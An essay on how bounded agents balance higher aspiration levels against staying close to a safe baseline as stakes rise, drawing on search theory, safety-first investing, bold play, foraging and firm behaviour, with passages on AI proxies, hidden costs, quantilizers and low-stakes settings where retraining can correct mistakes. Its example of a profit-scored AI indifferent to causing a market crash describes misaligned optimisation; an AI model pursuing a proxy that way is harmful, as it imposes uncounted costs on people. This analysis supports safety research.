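# High Stakes, Higher Aims and Smaller Departures: A Conflict in the Design of Bounded Agents

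## The two demands that high stakes make

A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited time, knowledge or computing power, or one whose designers have deliberately limited how hard it pursues its goal. People, firms and animals are bounded in the first sense, and some proposed AI systems in the second. A bounded agent has to decide when a result is good enough and how far to depart from familiar courses of action. High stakes, meaning large gains or losses that depend on the choice, give the agent a reason to hold out for a better result and a reason to stay close to what experience has shown to be safe. These reasons can conflict because better results often require unfamiliar actions.

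In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, doctors could not cure metastatic breast cancer, and a patient who accepted standard chemotherapy had a short life expectancy. Earlier studies had found that tumours responded more often to higher doses of certain drugs. Oncologists therefore tried doses that the bone marrow could not withstand, then gave the patient a transplant of her own stem cells. Use of the transplant for breast cancer in North America rose six-fold from 1989 to 1995, years before the main randomised trials reported their results.

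Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, later pooled the records of 866 women from six such trials. The high doses held the disease in check for a median of 11.0 months, against 8.3 months in the control groups. Median survival was 2.16 years against 2.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy*, combined 14 trials of 5,747 women at high risk whose cancer had not yet spread to distant organs. The risk of dying from the treatment itself was about 3.4 times as high with the high doses, though the margin of error was wide (1.3 to 8.9 times). Disease-free survival improved modestly. Overall survival again showed no significant difference, though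 neither analysis rules out a small benefit.

A patient in 1992 had none of these figures. The more she stood to lose, the worse it looked to settle for the standard regimen, and the worse it looked to try an unproven one that might kill her. Her position contains two separate claims about what an agent should do as the stakes rise:

- It should raise its aspiration level, the result it counts as good enough.
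- It should depart less from the baseline, the range of actions that experience has shown to be safe on average.

In the first claim, "higher" has to mean higher relative to what is on offer. If every house price in a city doubles, for example, a seller who doubles her minimum price has not become more demanding.

### The basic terms

The bounded agent entered economics as a replacement for an idealised one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his environment thoroughly, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. Someone with one week to find a flat in an unfamiliar city lacks such thorough knowledge, because she cannot see every flat and does not know what will be listed the following week.

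One way for her to cope is to satisfice, which means searching until she finds an option that meets her aspiration level and then stopping. A seller satisfices, for example, if she takes the first offer of at least $300,000 for her house. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research on this behaviour. They found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the agent lacks that knowledge. Many high-stakes decisions are rare and poorly understood, so they probably involve uncertainty more often than risk.

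A baseline is a distribution of actions, each with its usual frequency. For the cancer patient, it would be the mix of regimens that oncologists ordinarily prescribe. For AI systems, *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, suggests a baseline that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. A baseline that is safe "on average" may still include some harmful actions.

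Agents also need a way to tell good results from bad, and the available measure is usually a proxy, a score that only approximates what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its designers might reward it for few outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Both are easy to measure, but the grid's operators and customers care about other things too.

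A hidden cost is any harm that the proxy leaves out. MIRI's example is a system that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and scored on its profits, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a theoretical paper, describes one way in which hidden costs build up. The agent keeps moving resources away from things that the proxy omits and towards things that it counts, until the score and the true value diverge. The paper derives conditions under which this must happen. Ordinary actions have hidden costs too. For example, a human trader slightly raises the risk of a crash. The symbol k stands for the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from the baseline.

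Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real goal when someone optimises it hard. A drug trial from the late 1980s is an example. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack seemed to be at risk of sudden death, so researchers tested whether drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The drugs suppressed the beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality on two of them than on placebo, and the investigators stopped using those two, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this kind of failure causal Goodhart. The proxy and the goal go together until someone intervenes on the proxy, because the link between them was not causal in the right way. The paper also describes an adversarial form, in which other agents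 manipulate the proxy. This form is even harder to observe while optimisation is still weak, so a cautious pilot run may give no warning.

The cancer trials are a weaker example of Goodhart's law than the heart trial. Survival did not fall with the high doses and, if anything, improved slightly. Berry and colleagues note that women in both groups lived about one year after their disease progressed, and that this added noise which diluted the earlier advantage. The proxy overstated the benefit, which is a less serious fault than pointing in the wrong direction.

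### When the demands conflict

The two demands do not conflict by definition. Suppose that oncologists already prescribe ten regimens and know which works best. A patient who raises her aspiration level then chooses that one, a choice her doctors have seen many times.

Even here there is a kind of departure, because the best regimen now turns up more often than in ordinary practice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies an agent that judges each plan by the worst of the world-models it still finds credible. In one example from the paper, a human mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads yields more reward. The pessimistic agent learns to favour heads, and an observer could soon tell its behaviour from the mentor's. But the agent has only changed how often it takes familiar actions, which most people would not call dangerous.

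The conflict arises when better results lie further from the baseline. Marklund and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that danger lies in that direction too. They contrast two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose untrained neural network produces arbitrary movements will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Under the conditions of their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, catastrophe results from competence, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes the results both valuable and safe. This explains why the best place to stop may lie somewhere between the baseline and the maximum. However, the model assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy, so it does not measure how dangerous any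 existing system is.

The demands can also conflict when better results are no further away but are harder to verify. For example, a test might recognise 90% of the options that meet the bar and wrongly pass 5% of those that do not. If half of all options meet the bar, about 95% of the options that pass the test meet it. If the bar is raised until only one option in a hundred meets it, that share falls to about 15% (own arithmetic), even though the test's error rates have not changed. An agent that wants both a higher bar and the same confidence needs a better test, and if none exists, it has to give up one or the other.

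### Three meanings of "high stakes"

People use "high stakes" for at least three different situations, and the two demands do not respond to them in the same way.

The simplest case is a change of scale, in which every payoff grows by the same factor. A hospital that applies one protocol to 1,000 patients instead of ten multiplies the expected benefits and harms by 100. In other cases, losses grow faster than gains. A trader who holds ten times as many shares earns ten times as much when the price rises, but if she has to sell quickly, her own sales push the price down, and she can lose more than ten times as much.

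The third situation is the single irreversible loss. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes settings for AI systems, following a definition by the researcher Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. More exactly, the most damage any single decision can do, multiplied by the delay before retraining can correct the system, must be small relative to the total value at stake. Their example is an AI research assistant working in an offline datacentre that its developers regularly reset. The distinction depends on whether there is time to correct a mistake. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, because the possible damage and the total value would grow by the same factor.

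### Why scale alone changes nothing

An expected-value maximiser weights each possible payoff by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the largest sum. If an action yields payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor λ changes each action's expected value from E to λE, so the action with the highest expected value stays the same.

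Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, describes an agent that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An expected-value maximiser takes the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. It also gambles when the amounts are a thousand times larger, because $50,000 is still more than $40,000.

Risk aversion alone does not make scale matter. An agent that values money by its square root takes the sure $40 and would also take the sure $40,000. Scale can matter when the agent also has savings that do not grow with the bet. An agent that owns $1,000 and values its total wealth by the logarithm finds the small gamble as good as a certain total of about $1,049. The safe option would give it a total of $1,040, so it gambles. At a hundred times the scale, the gamble is as good as a certain total of about $3,317 and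 the safe option gives $5,000, so it plays safe (own arithmetic).

For a change of scale to alter the choice, then, something in the problem must fail to scale along with the payoffs. Four candidates recur in the literature:

- **The cost of search.** If a second medical opinion costs $500 whatever the illness, it is worth more when more depends on the diagnosis. A fixed search cost therefore favours a higher aspiration level, and the search models of the 1950s and 1960s turn this into an exact rule.
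- **A survival level.** A firm with $1 million in reserve can shrug off a loss of $100,000 but not one ten times as large. This usually favours caution, although an agent already below the level it needs may do best with bold play, staking heavily on the few outcomes that would save it.
- **A ceiling on harm.** If designers will tolerate only a fixed amount of expected damage, larger payoffs use up that allowance sooner and the permitted departure shrinks.
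- **Error in the proxy.** If hidden costs grow in step with the gains that the proxy records, nothing changes. If they grow faster, caution becomes more valuable, and if they grow more slowly, ambition does.

As an invented example, suppose x measures how far an agent departs from the baseline. Each unit of departure brings a gain of 12, while the extra hidden harm is 6x², which starts small and grows increasingly fast. A designer who knew both curves would allow the departure that maximizes gain minus harm. The table gives the result for several kinds of rise in the stakes (own arithmetic).

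| What changes | Best departure | Gain | Hidden harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gains and harms both × 4 | 1 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Gains × 4, harms unchanged | 4 | 192 | 96 | 96 |
| Gains × 4, harms × 16 | 0.25 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gains and harms both × 4, with harm capped at 6 | 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

When gains and harms grow together, the best departure stays the same. When only the gains grow, the designer should let the agent depart four times as far, and when harms grow faster than gains, only a quarter as far. The cap in the last row halves both the departure and the gain, which falls from 48 to 24. An agent that insisted on a gain of 48 would have to break the cap to reach it. The exact figures depend on the curves, which real designers do not know because the proxy is assumed not to measure the harm.

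Most of the literature addresses one of the two demands at a time. Research on satisficing, such as the work Artinger and colleagues survey, centres on aspiration levels. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is about caution, and its main result is that, with high probability, the agent gains nothing by causing an event that has never happened before. MIRI's announcement comes closer to joining the two. It describes a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring part of a baseline, which gives up some of the benefits of extraordinary strategies to avoid some of their risks, but how that balance should shift as the stakes rise is a separate question.

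## Search costs, survival levels and targets, 1952 to 1970

Economists and mathematicians formalized both demands between 1952 and 1970. Models of search, in which a seller or a job hunter decides how long to hold out, supported a higher aspiration level, while models of ruin, in which an investor tries to stay above a minimum, supported caution. Models of gambling then showed that a fixed minimum can also make taking very large risks the best policy.

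### The house seller

Simon also used the example of a house seller with an aspiration level of $15,000. He raised the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both may be satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time. A seller offered $16,000 then has to accept or reject it before he sees the next offer, and the offer of $25,000 may never come.

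In an appendix, Simon calculated the lowest price a seller should accept if he knows how likely every price is on every future day. Each day, the seller should accept any offer above the average price he can expect if he refuses it and keeps choosing well. If there is a last day, on which he will take whatever he can get, he can work backwards from it to find the lowest acceptable price for each earlier day.

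Suppose that the seller receives one offer a day and that every price between zero and S is equally likely. On the last day he gets 50% of S on average, so on the day before he should reject anything lower. He can then expect to sell for 62.5% of S over those two days, so that is his minimum when two more days remain. With nine more days, the minimum is 85% of S (own arithmetic). More time makes the seller choosier, but because waiting costs nothing here, a larger S leaves these percentages unchanged.

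Simon doubted that real sellers could do this calculation, because it requires almost complete information about future offers. He expected them to start with a high price, watch what offers came in and adjust. He suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it does not. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also keep its aspiration level and look for new kinds of option. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it searches in this way instead of lowering its aspiration level. In a 1956 sequel, he used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that meets each of an organism's needs to a specified level.

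In this account, the bar depends on how easy it is to find good options. How much the agent stands to gain or lose does not directly affect it, so Simon's theory alone does not explain why high stakes should make anyone more ambitious.

### A fixed cost of search

The explanation came from taking the cost of search into account. In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler studied buyers who spend time or money on each price they look up. Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, and should choose the number at which the expected saving from asking one more is no greater than the cost of asking. In *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), John McCall let a job seeker decide after each offer whether to continue. If offers keep coming from the same distribution, the best policy is to accept the first one that reaches a fixed level R, which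 economists call the reservation level.

To find R, imagine a searcher who is undecided between taking an offer worth exactly R and searching on. Another draw costs her c. If the new offer is worth less than R, she can reject it and keep searching, and the prospect of further search is itself worth R to her. If the new offer is worth x, which is more than R, she gains x − R. She is undecided when the cost of a draw equals the expected gain:

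c = E[max(x − R, 0)]

When offers are equally likely anywhere between 0 and S, a draw beats R with probability (S − R)/S, and the average gain when it does is (S − R)/2. The cost must therefore equal (S − R)²/2S, which gives

R = S − √(2cS)

The table shows what happens when each draw costs 1 and the highest possible offer grows (own arithmetic).

| Highest offer (S) | Bar (R) | Bar as a share of S | Average number of draws | Average result after search costs |
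|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 10 | 180 |
| 20,000 | 19,800 | 99% | 100 | 19,800 |

This formal case for ambition depends on the cost of a draw staying at 1. If the cost grew in proportion to S, the searcher's bar would stay at 50%. If S is only 2, the average offer is worth no more than the cost of finding it, so she has no reason to search.

The bar approaches the maximum slowly as the stakes rise. Quadrupling the stakes halves the remaining gap, measured as a share of S, and doubles the length of the search. In the last row, the searcher ends up with a random offer from the best 1% of those available, much as a quantilizer picks at random from the top of its baseline.

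When the right bar is high, a small error in setting it can also lead to a large loss, especially if the error is upward. At S = 20,000, a searcher who sets her bar 100 too low loses about 17 on average compared with the best policy, and one who sets it 100 too high loses 50. With an error of 190, the loss is about 46 if the bar is too low and 1,805 if it is too high. A searcher who sets her bar 200 too high, an overestimate of only about 1%, never finds an acceptable offer (own arithmetic).

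Simon had anticipated optimal search in 1955, noting that if payoffs and the cost of finding options were measurable in the same units, one could speak of the best degree of persistence. He objected that agents do not generally know these costs. A second limitation, more important for the conflict with caution, is that the search model gives the searcher a reason to hold out for more because it leaves out the reasons to be careful. She sees exactly what each offer is worth, and a bad offer uses up one draw. Examining an unfamiliar option cannot harm her, and the best offers have no hidden drawbacks.

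### A limited time to search

Stakes can also rise because an agent will live with its choice for longer. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, study an agent that collects a reward in each of a fixed number of periods. If the reward from its current strategy is at least as high as its bar, the agent keeps that strategy for all the remaining periods; otherwise it tries another. A worker who can change jobs every year and stays once the salary is good enough is in roughly this position.

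An agent that is satisfied with any reward keeps the first strategy it tries, while one that is never satisfied draws a new reward in every period. Both earn the mean of all available rewards on average. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold for satisfaction is above the mean, but finite as long as time is finite. With two periods, for example, an agent that searches again can expect the mean in the second period, so it should not settle for less than that after the first.

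When rewards follow a bell curve and there are 100 periods, the best bar is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which roughly one strategy in 18 reaches. With 1,000 periods, it is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which fewer than one in 100 reaches (own arithmetic from the paper's formula). Doubling every reward would not change these figures. A fixed cost for each period of searching lowers the bar, and a high enough cost makes all search pointless. With such a cost, larger rewards raise the bar because the cost matters less relative to them, as in the reservation rule.

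The paper's case against perfectionism rests on the result that setting the bar too high is worse than setting it too low by the same amount. Landgren and colleagues infer that an agent unsure of what is available should aim lower. They also cite an earlier model by Meir Kohn and Steven Shavell, in which uncertainty can raise the bar because an agent that learns as it searches gains information from every draw. The two results are compatible because an agent that can revise its bar loses less by starting too high than one that must fix it in advance. Kohn and Shavell also found that risk aversion lowers the bar, so an agent that becomes more risk-averse as the stakes rise would have a reason to search less.

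Where an agent gets its idea of a good result also affects how well it does. Landgren and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents that judged what was available only from peers who were doing better. These agents did much worse than agents that knew the true distribution. Those that set their targets above the average of their more successful peers were never satisfied.

The shape of the distribution also affects how high to aim and how much risk to take. Economic growth in rich countries has a long left tail because recessions tend to be larger than booms. A few bad years pull the mean down, so growth above the mean is common, and a government should not settle for average growth in an ordinary year. The long left tail also makes risk-taking more harmful. Landgren and colleagues therefore recommend economic policy that is less risky and more ambitious relative to the mean. Private wealth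 has a long right tail, and a few enormous successes pull the mean up. The paper recommends taking more risk here but setting a lower target relative to the mean, since an investor who holds out for a result above the mean may turn down most of the successes within reach.

This example shows that ambition does not always require risk. When the worst outcomes are much further from the mean than the best ones, an agent can do better than average largely by avoiding disasters. The advice does not apply to an agent whose target is higher than anything ordinary actions achieve.

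### The disaster level

The searchers described so far can lose only the time and money they spend on searching. An agent that faces ruin needs a different kind of aspiration level. Simon suggested that when actions have uncertain outcomes, an agent might look for one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The aspiration level then becomes a guaranteed minimum. This rule is very cautious, and it selects no action when every available action might end badly.

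The economist A. D. Roy had proposed a less strict rule in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). His investor names a disaster level, such as the return below which she could not pay her debts, and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of falling below it. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen and colleagues, 2000) compares returns below this level to consumption too low for survival, and suggests that it may be better to treat them all as equally risky. Ignoring how far returns fall below the level makes sense when the result is death or bankruptcy, but less sense for an investor who would much rather lose 10% than 50%.

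If returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of falling below a disaster level d depends on a single ratio:

(μ − d)/σ

This is the number of standard deviations by which the disaster level lies below the mean, and Roy's investor wants it as large as possible. If returns follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means a 2.3% chance of disaster. Real returns often do not, and without any assumption about their shape, a ratio of 2 guarantees only that the chance is no more than 20% (own arithmetic). *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to other distributions. Its version equals the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, when returns follow a bell curve.

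In an invented example, a steady fund has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a volatile fund has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table gives the chance that each fund's return falls below three disaster levels, assuming returns follow a bell curve (own arithmetic).

| Disaster level | Steady fund falls below it | Volatile fund falls below it |
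|---|---|---|
| −5% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| 4% | 42% | 31% |
| 12% | 92% | 57% |

At a disaster level of −5%, Roy's investor picks the steady fund, although it has half the expected return. This is the formal case for caution. Returns above the disaster level don't count, however large they are, so Roy's rule on its own gives the investor no reason to aim higher. If a bank account pays a guaranteed return above that level, she should put all her money in it, because her chance of disaster is then zero.

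The size of the stakes matters because the investor's reserves are limited. Suppose she can absorb a loss of $10,000. If she invests $100,000, her disaster level is −10%, and the steady fund has about one chance in 740 of falling below it. If she invests $1 million, her disaster level is −1%, and the chance is more than one in nine (own arithmetic). The fund is the same, but the larger holding gives her good reason to keep most of her money somewhere safer.

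If the disaster level rises further, above about 1.4%, the advice reverses because the volatile fund becomes less likely to fall short. An investor can rationally have a disaster level this high, for example because she owes interest that she can pay only out of her returns. At 12%, both funds will probably fall short, and volatility itself becomes an advantage. A fund with the same 5% mean as the steady one but a standard deviation of 20 points would miss the 12% level 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the steady fund (own arithmetic). Under Roy's rule, the investor would then take on more risk for no increase in average return.

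Roy's principle contains a safeguard against this. As Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe it in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, the investor minimises the chance of disaster, provided that her expected final wealth is at least the disaster level. Neither fund meets that condition when the level is 12%. Chiu and colleagues find that, for investors who can adjust their portfolios continuously, dropping the condition either makes the problem trivial or turns it into an attempt to reach a target, which requires trading with large amounts of borrowed money.

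### Bold play

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied how to pursue a target when nothing else matters. As Shepp (2009) describes their problem, a gambler in a casino has less money than he owes the mafia, who will kill him unless he repays the full debt. He wants to maximize his chance of surviving.

The simplest version is a game called red and black. On each bet, the gambler stakes any amount up to all he has, wins the same amount with probability p and loses his stake otherwise. He stops when he reaches his target or has nothing left. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article based on the book, compares timid and bold play. A timid gambler stakes one unit every time. A bold gambler stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

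On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so a bet on red wins with probability 18/38, or about 47.4%. A gambler who has 25 units and needs 100 can get there with two bold bets, first doubling 25 to 50 and then 50 to 100. He has to win both, which happens with probability

(18/38)² ≈ 22.4%

For timid play, let q = 1 − p be the chance of losing a bet. Siegrist derives the chance of reaching a target of a units from a start of x units:

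((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1)

With x = 25, a = 100 and q/p = 20/18, this comes to about 0.03%, or roughly one chance in 2,900 (own arithmetic).

The difference arises because the casino takes an average of 2/38, or about 5.3%, of everything the gambler stakes. The bold gambler stakes about 49 units on average. The timid gambler plays about 474 games at one unit each, which costs him nearly all of the 25 units he brought (own arithmetic from Siegrist's formulas). In a fair game, both would succeed exactly 25% of the time.

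Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable, though other strategies may do equally well. The higher the target, the more a gambler loses by playing timidly, as the table shows for a gambler who starts with 25 units (own arithmetic).

| Target | Chance with one-unit bets | Chance with bold play |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 89% | 95% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 47.4% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 22.4% |
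| 200 | about 1 in 110 million | 10.6% |

A gambler who needs only one more unit gives up little by being careful, but one who needs 75 more has almost no chance unless he stakes everything.

A limit on bet size therefore protects the casino's customers from sudden ruin but also takes away most of their chance of success. For the gambler who needs 100, the best chance falls from 22.4% to 9.6% if he may stake at most five units at a time, and to 0.03% if he may stake only one (own arithmetic). These figures rely on a theorem that *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) attributes to J. Ernest Wilkins. According to the theorem, staking as much as the limit allows is still optimal when the target is a whole multiple of the limit, as it is here.

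With other limits, staking the maximum can be a mistake. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. If he stakes 30 and loses, he has 19, and three wins in a row take him to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If he stakes 29 and loses, he has 20, and three wins take him to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg proved that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, then for any unfavourable odds a slightly smaller stake improves on bold play at some fortune. These results refine the size of the stakes, but they don't make timid play attractive in an unfavourable game that allows larger bets.

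When the odds favour the gambler, small bets are better because they let his advantage build up before a run of bad luck can ruin him. If he won each bet with probability 20/38, one-unit bets would take him from 25 to 100 about 93% of the time, while two bold bets would do so only 27.7% of the time (own arithmetic). Sheldon Ross proved that one-unit bets are optimal in this case if the gambler must bet in whole units. If he could divide his money without limit, he could reach the target with certainty, according to the teaching notes *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable*.

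But small bets take time. The 93% figure requires almost 1,300 games on average (own arithmetic from Siegrist's formula), and a gambler who has to pay his debt after ten games cannot win 75 units by betting one unit at a time. A firm with profitable projects and patient lenders resembles the gambler with favourable odds. If its lenders instead demand full repayment next week, it may have to bet boldly even though its projects are good.

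### The risks that a higher bar demands

Dubins and Savage's gambler values only reaching the target. He plays boldly because that gives him the best chance, not because he enjoys risk. If the target were 25 units, he would already have enough and would not bet. With a target of 100 and nothing else changed, he accepts a 77.6% chance of losing everything. In *Rethinking Risk*, Davies defines risk as the chance of failing to reach one's aspirations, and argues that this may explain some of the behaviour that economists attribute to loss aversion or to the way people value extra money.

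A higher aspiration level can also lead an agent to choose options it knows less about. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe a learning algorithm that scores each action by subtracting the aspiration level from its average reward and multiplying the result by the number of times the agent has tried it. In one of their examples, the agent has tried one action seven times with an average reward of 0.4 and another only twice with an average of 0.6. The agent chooses the more familiar action when the aspiration level is 0.3, which both averages exceed, and the less familiar one when the level is 0.7, which neither average reaches.

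The switch comes at a level of 0.32, while both actions still satisfy the agent (own arithmetic). This behaviour follows from how Tamatsukuri and Takahashi built the algorithm, so it does not show that every satisficer must act this way. Exploration is also harmless in their setting, since the worst result of a trial is a reward of zero. The same response to a higher level would be dangerous where an unfamiliar action could cause lasting damage.

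Simon's agent can look for new options, as some of Simon's students and friends did when he gave them a problem that offered either a very large profit or ruin. It can also lower its aspiration level when it finds nothing satisfactory. The indebted gambler can do neither, because his creditors set the target and the casino sets the bets. An agent whose aspiration level rises with the stakes and never falls is in the same position. Once safe actions can no longer reach that level, the actions most likely to ruin the agent may also give it the best chance of success, even if it has no taste for risk.

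## Studies of people, firms and animals since 1980

The sellers and gamblers in these models follow whichever strategy is mathematically best. Since about 1980, biologists, management researchers and economists have studied how real agents behave when they have more to gain or lose. Their findings show which responses occur, under what conditions, and sometimes what the agents lose by them. The findings alone cannot show how an agent ought to behave, because a common response to high stakes may be a mistake.

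### Birds short of food

A small bird in winter must eat enough by dusk to survive the night, much as the gambler must win enough to repay the mafia. In *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1981), the biologist David Stephens assumed that such a bird minimises its chance of starving. If two feeding places offer the same average amount of food, the bird should choose the steadier one when that average meets its needs and the more variable one when it does not. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

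This is the reasoning of Roy's investor, with the bird's food requirement as the disaster level. Suppose a bird needs 100 seeds before dark and can expect 90 at either of two places. If its intake at each place follows a bell curve, its chance of falling short is 98% where the standard deviation is 5 seeds and 69% where it is 20 (own arithmetic).

In *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1980), Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered captive yellow-eyed juncos, a small American songbird, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and an uncertain number with the same average. Birds eating fast enough to meet their daily needs tended to prefer the fixed reward, while those eating too slowly tended to prefer the uncertain one. In a 1990 experiment, Caraco's group changed the temperature instead. The juncos favoured the fixed reward at 19°C and the uncertain one at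 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

Later reviewers doubted that the energy-budget rule holds for most animals. In *Risky Theories* (1996), Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals usually preferred the fixed option or showed no preference when the amount of food varied, but nearly always preferred the variable option when the delay before the food varied. The rule does not predict this difference, because both kinds of variation make total intake less certain. A simpler explanation is that animals give extra weight to food that comes quickly, so an occasional very short wait makes up for the long ones. In *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (2013), Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden concluded that the theory behind the rule was sound but the experimental support was weak.

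Even the successful experiments tested only part of what the gambler does. The two options gave the same average amount of food, and the juncos knew both from earlier trials. The experiments therefore do not show that a hungry animal would accept a lower average for a better chance of survival, or that it would try something unfamiliar.

### Firms in trouble

Management researchers have made two opposite predictions about firms that are doing badly. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that a threat to vital interests makes individuals, groups and organisations more rigid. They attend to fewer sources of information, and a smaller group at the top takes control. Both changes push them towards their most practised response. Staw and colleagues based this argument on existing research, including laboratory work on stress, and collected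 no new data.

The other prediction comes from the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March developed in the 1960s from ideas like Simon's. In this theory, a firm that performs below its aspiration level looks for solutions until its performance recovers. Researchers who apply prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, add that managers treat results below the aspiration level as losses and take more risks to escape them. Greve (2003), in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, combined the two ideas to predict when Japanese shipbuilders would add to their production assets.

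Both predictions have some support. Amabile and Conti (1999) found that working conditions that support creativity deteriorated during a large round of job cuts at a company and partly recovered afterwards. This fits the idea of rigidity, although the study covers only one firm. A 2018 review by Hart Posen and colleagues found that only a little more than half of the relevant studies supported the claim that poor performance triggers search. The rest found no significant effect or the opposite one.

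*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, a meta-analysis of 259 results from 154 studies, found that firms' responses to performance feedback vary widely. The evidence was stronger that firms respond by searching than that they respond by changing what they do. A firm that misses its target may therefore commission research or consider new products without departing far from its usual business.

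Neither prediction can be used to judge whether the firm is right. A practised response is close to the firm's baseline, but it is safe only while the conditions that made it safe persist. Staw and colleagues recognised that rigidity can help an organisation when the threat is familiar and harm it when its environment has changed. Four decades later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and done little to develop it. The paper called for clearer accounts of which threats cause rigidity and when rigidity is appropriate.

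A firm can also respond in both ways at once. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study examined newspapers that faced competition from the internet. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, he concluded that managers had to see the change as a threat before they would move money into the new business, but that this perception also made them cling more tightly to their existing ways of working. A newspaper in this position raises its investment and ambitions but keeps its routines, so whether it appears bold or rigid depends on whether a study measures spending or working methods.

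### The target and the survival point

James March and Zur Shapira tried to explain when decision-makers become bold and when they become cautious. Their *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) reviewed studies of how executives think about risk. Managers paid little attention to probability estimates, and their choices depended strongly on which performance targets they had in mind. They also distinguished sharply between taking risks, which they considered part of their job, and gambling.

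In a 1992 article, *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention*, March and Shapira turned this into a model with two reference points, an aspiration level and a survival point at which the agent's resources run out. When an agent is below its aspiration level and focuses on reaching it, it takes more risk the further below it is. If it focuses on survival instead, it takes more risk the further it is above the survival point, because it can lose more before its resources run out.

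Suppose a firm has a survival point of 0 and a target of 100. With resources of 20, it is 80 short of its target but only 20 from ruin. Its managers will take large risks if they are thinking about the target and small ones if they are thinking about survival. With resources of 90, the pattern reverses, because the firm is only 10 short of its target but 90 from ruin.

The model can therefore account for both bold and rigid firms. This is also a weakness, because a researcher who does not know what the managers were attending to can explain either outcome afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling attention in experiments. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, reports four randomised studies of people choosing between safer and riskier options. People who focused on the target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it, and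 a focus on survival reversed this effect. The fewer resources people had, the more their focus affected their choices.

Researchers have used a firm's size as a rough guide to how close it is to the survival point. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, studied when shipbuilders expanded their factories, which is expensive and hard to reverse. They argued that large stocks of resources protect managers from the threat of failure. As performance fell further below the aspiration level, small firms became less likely to expand, while large firms became more likely to expand or did not react.

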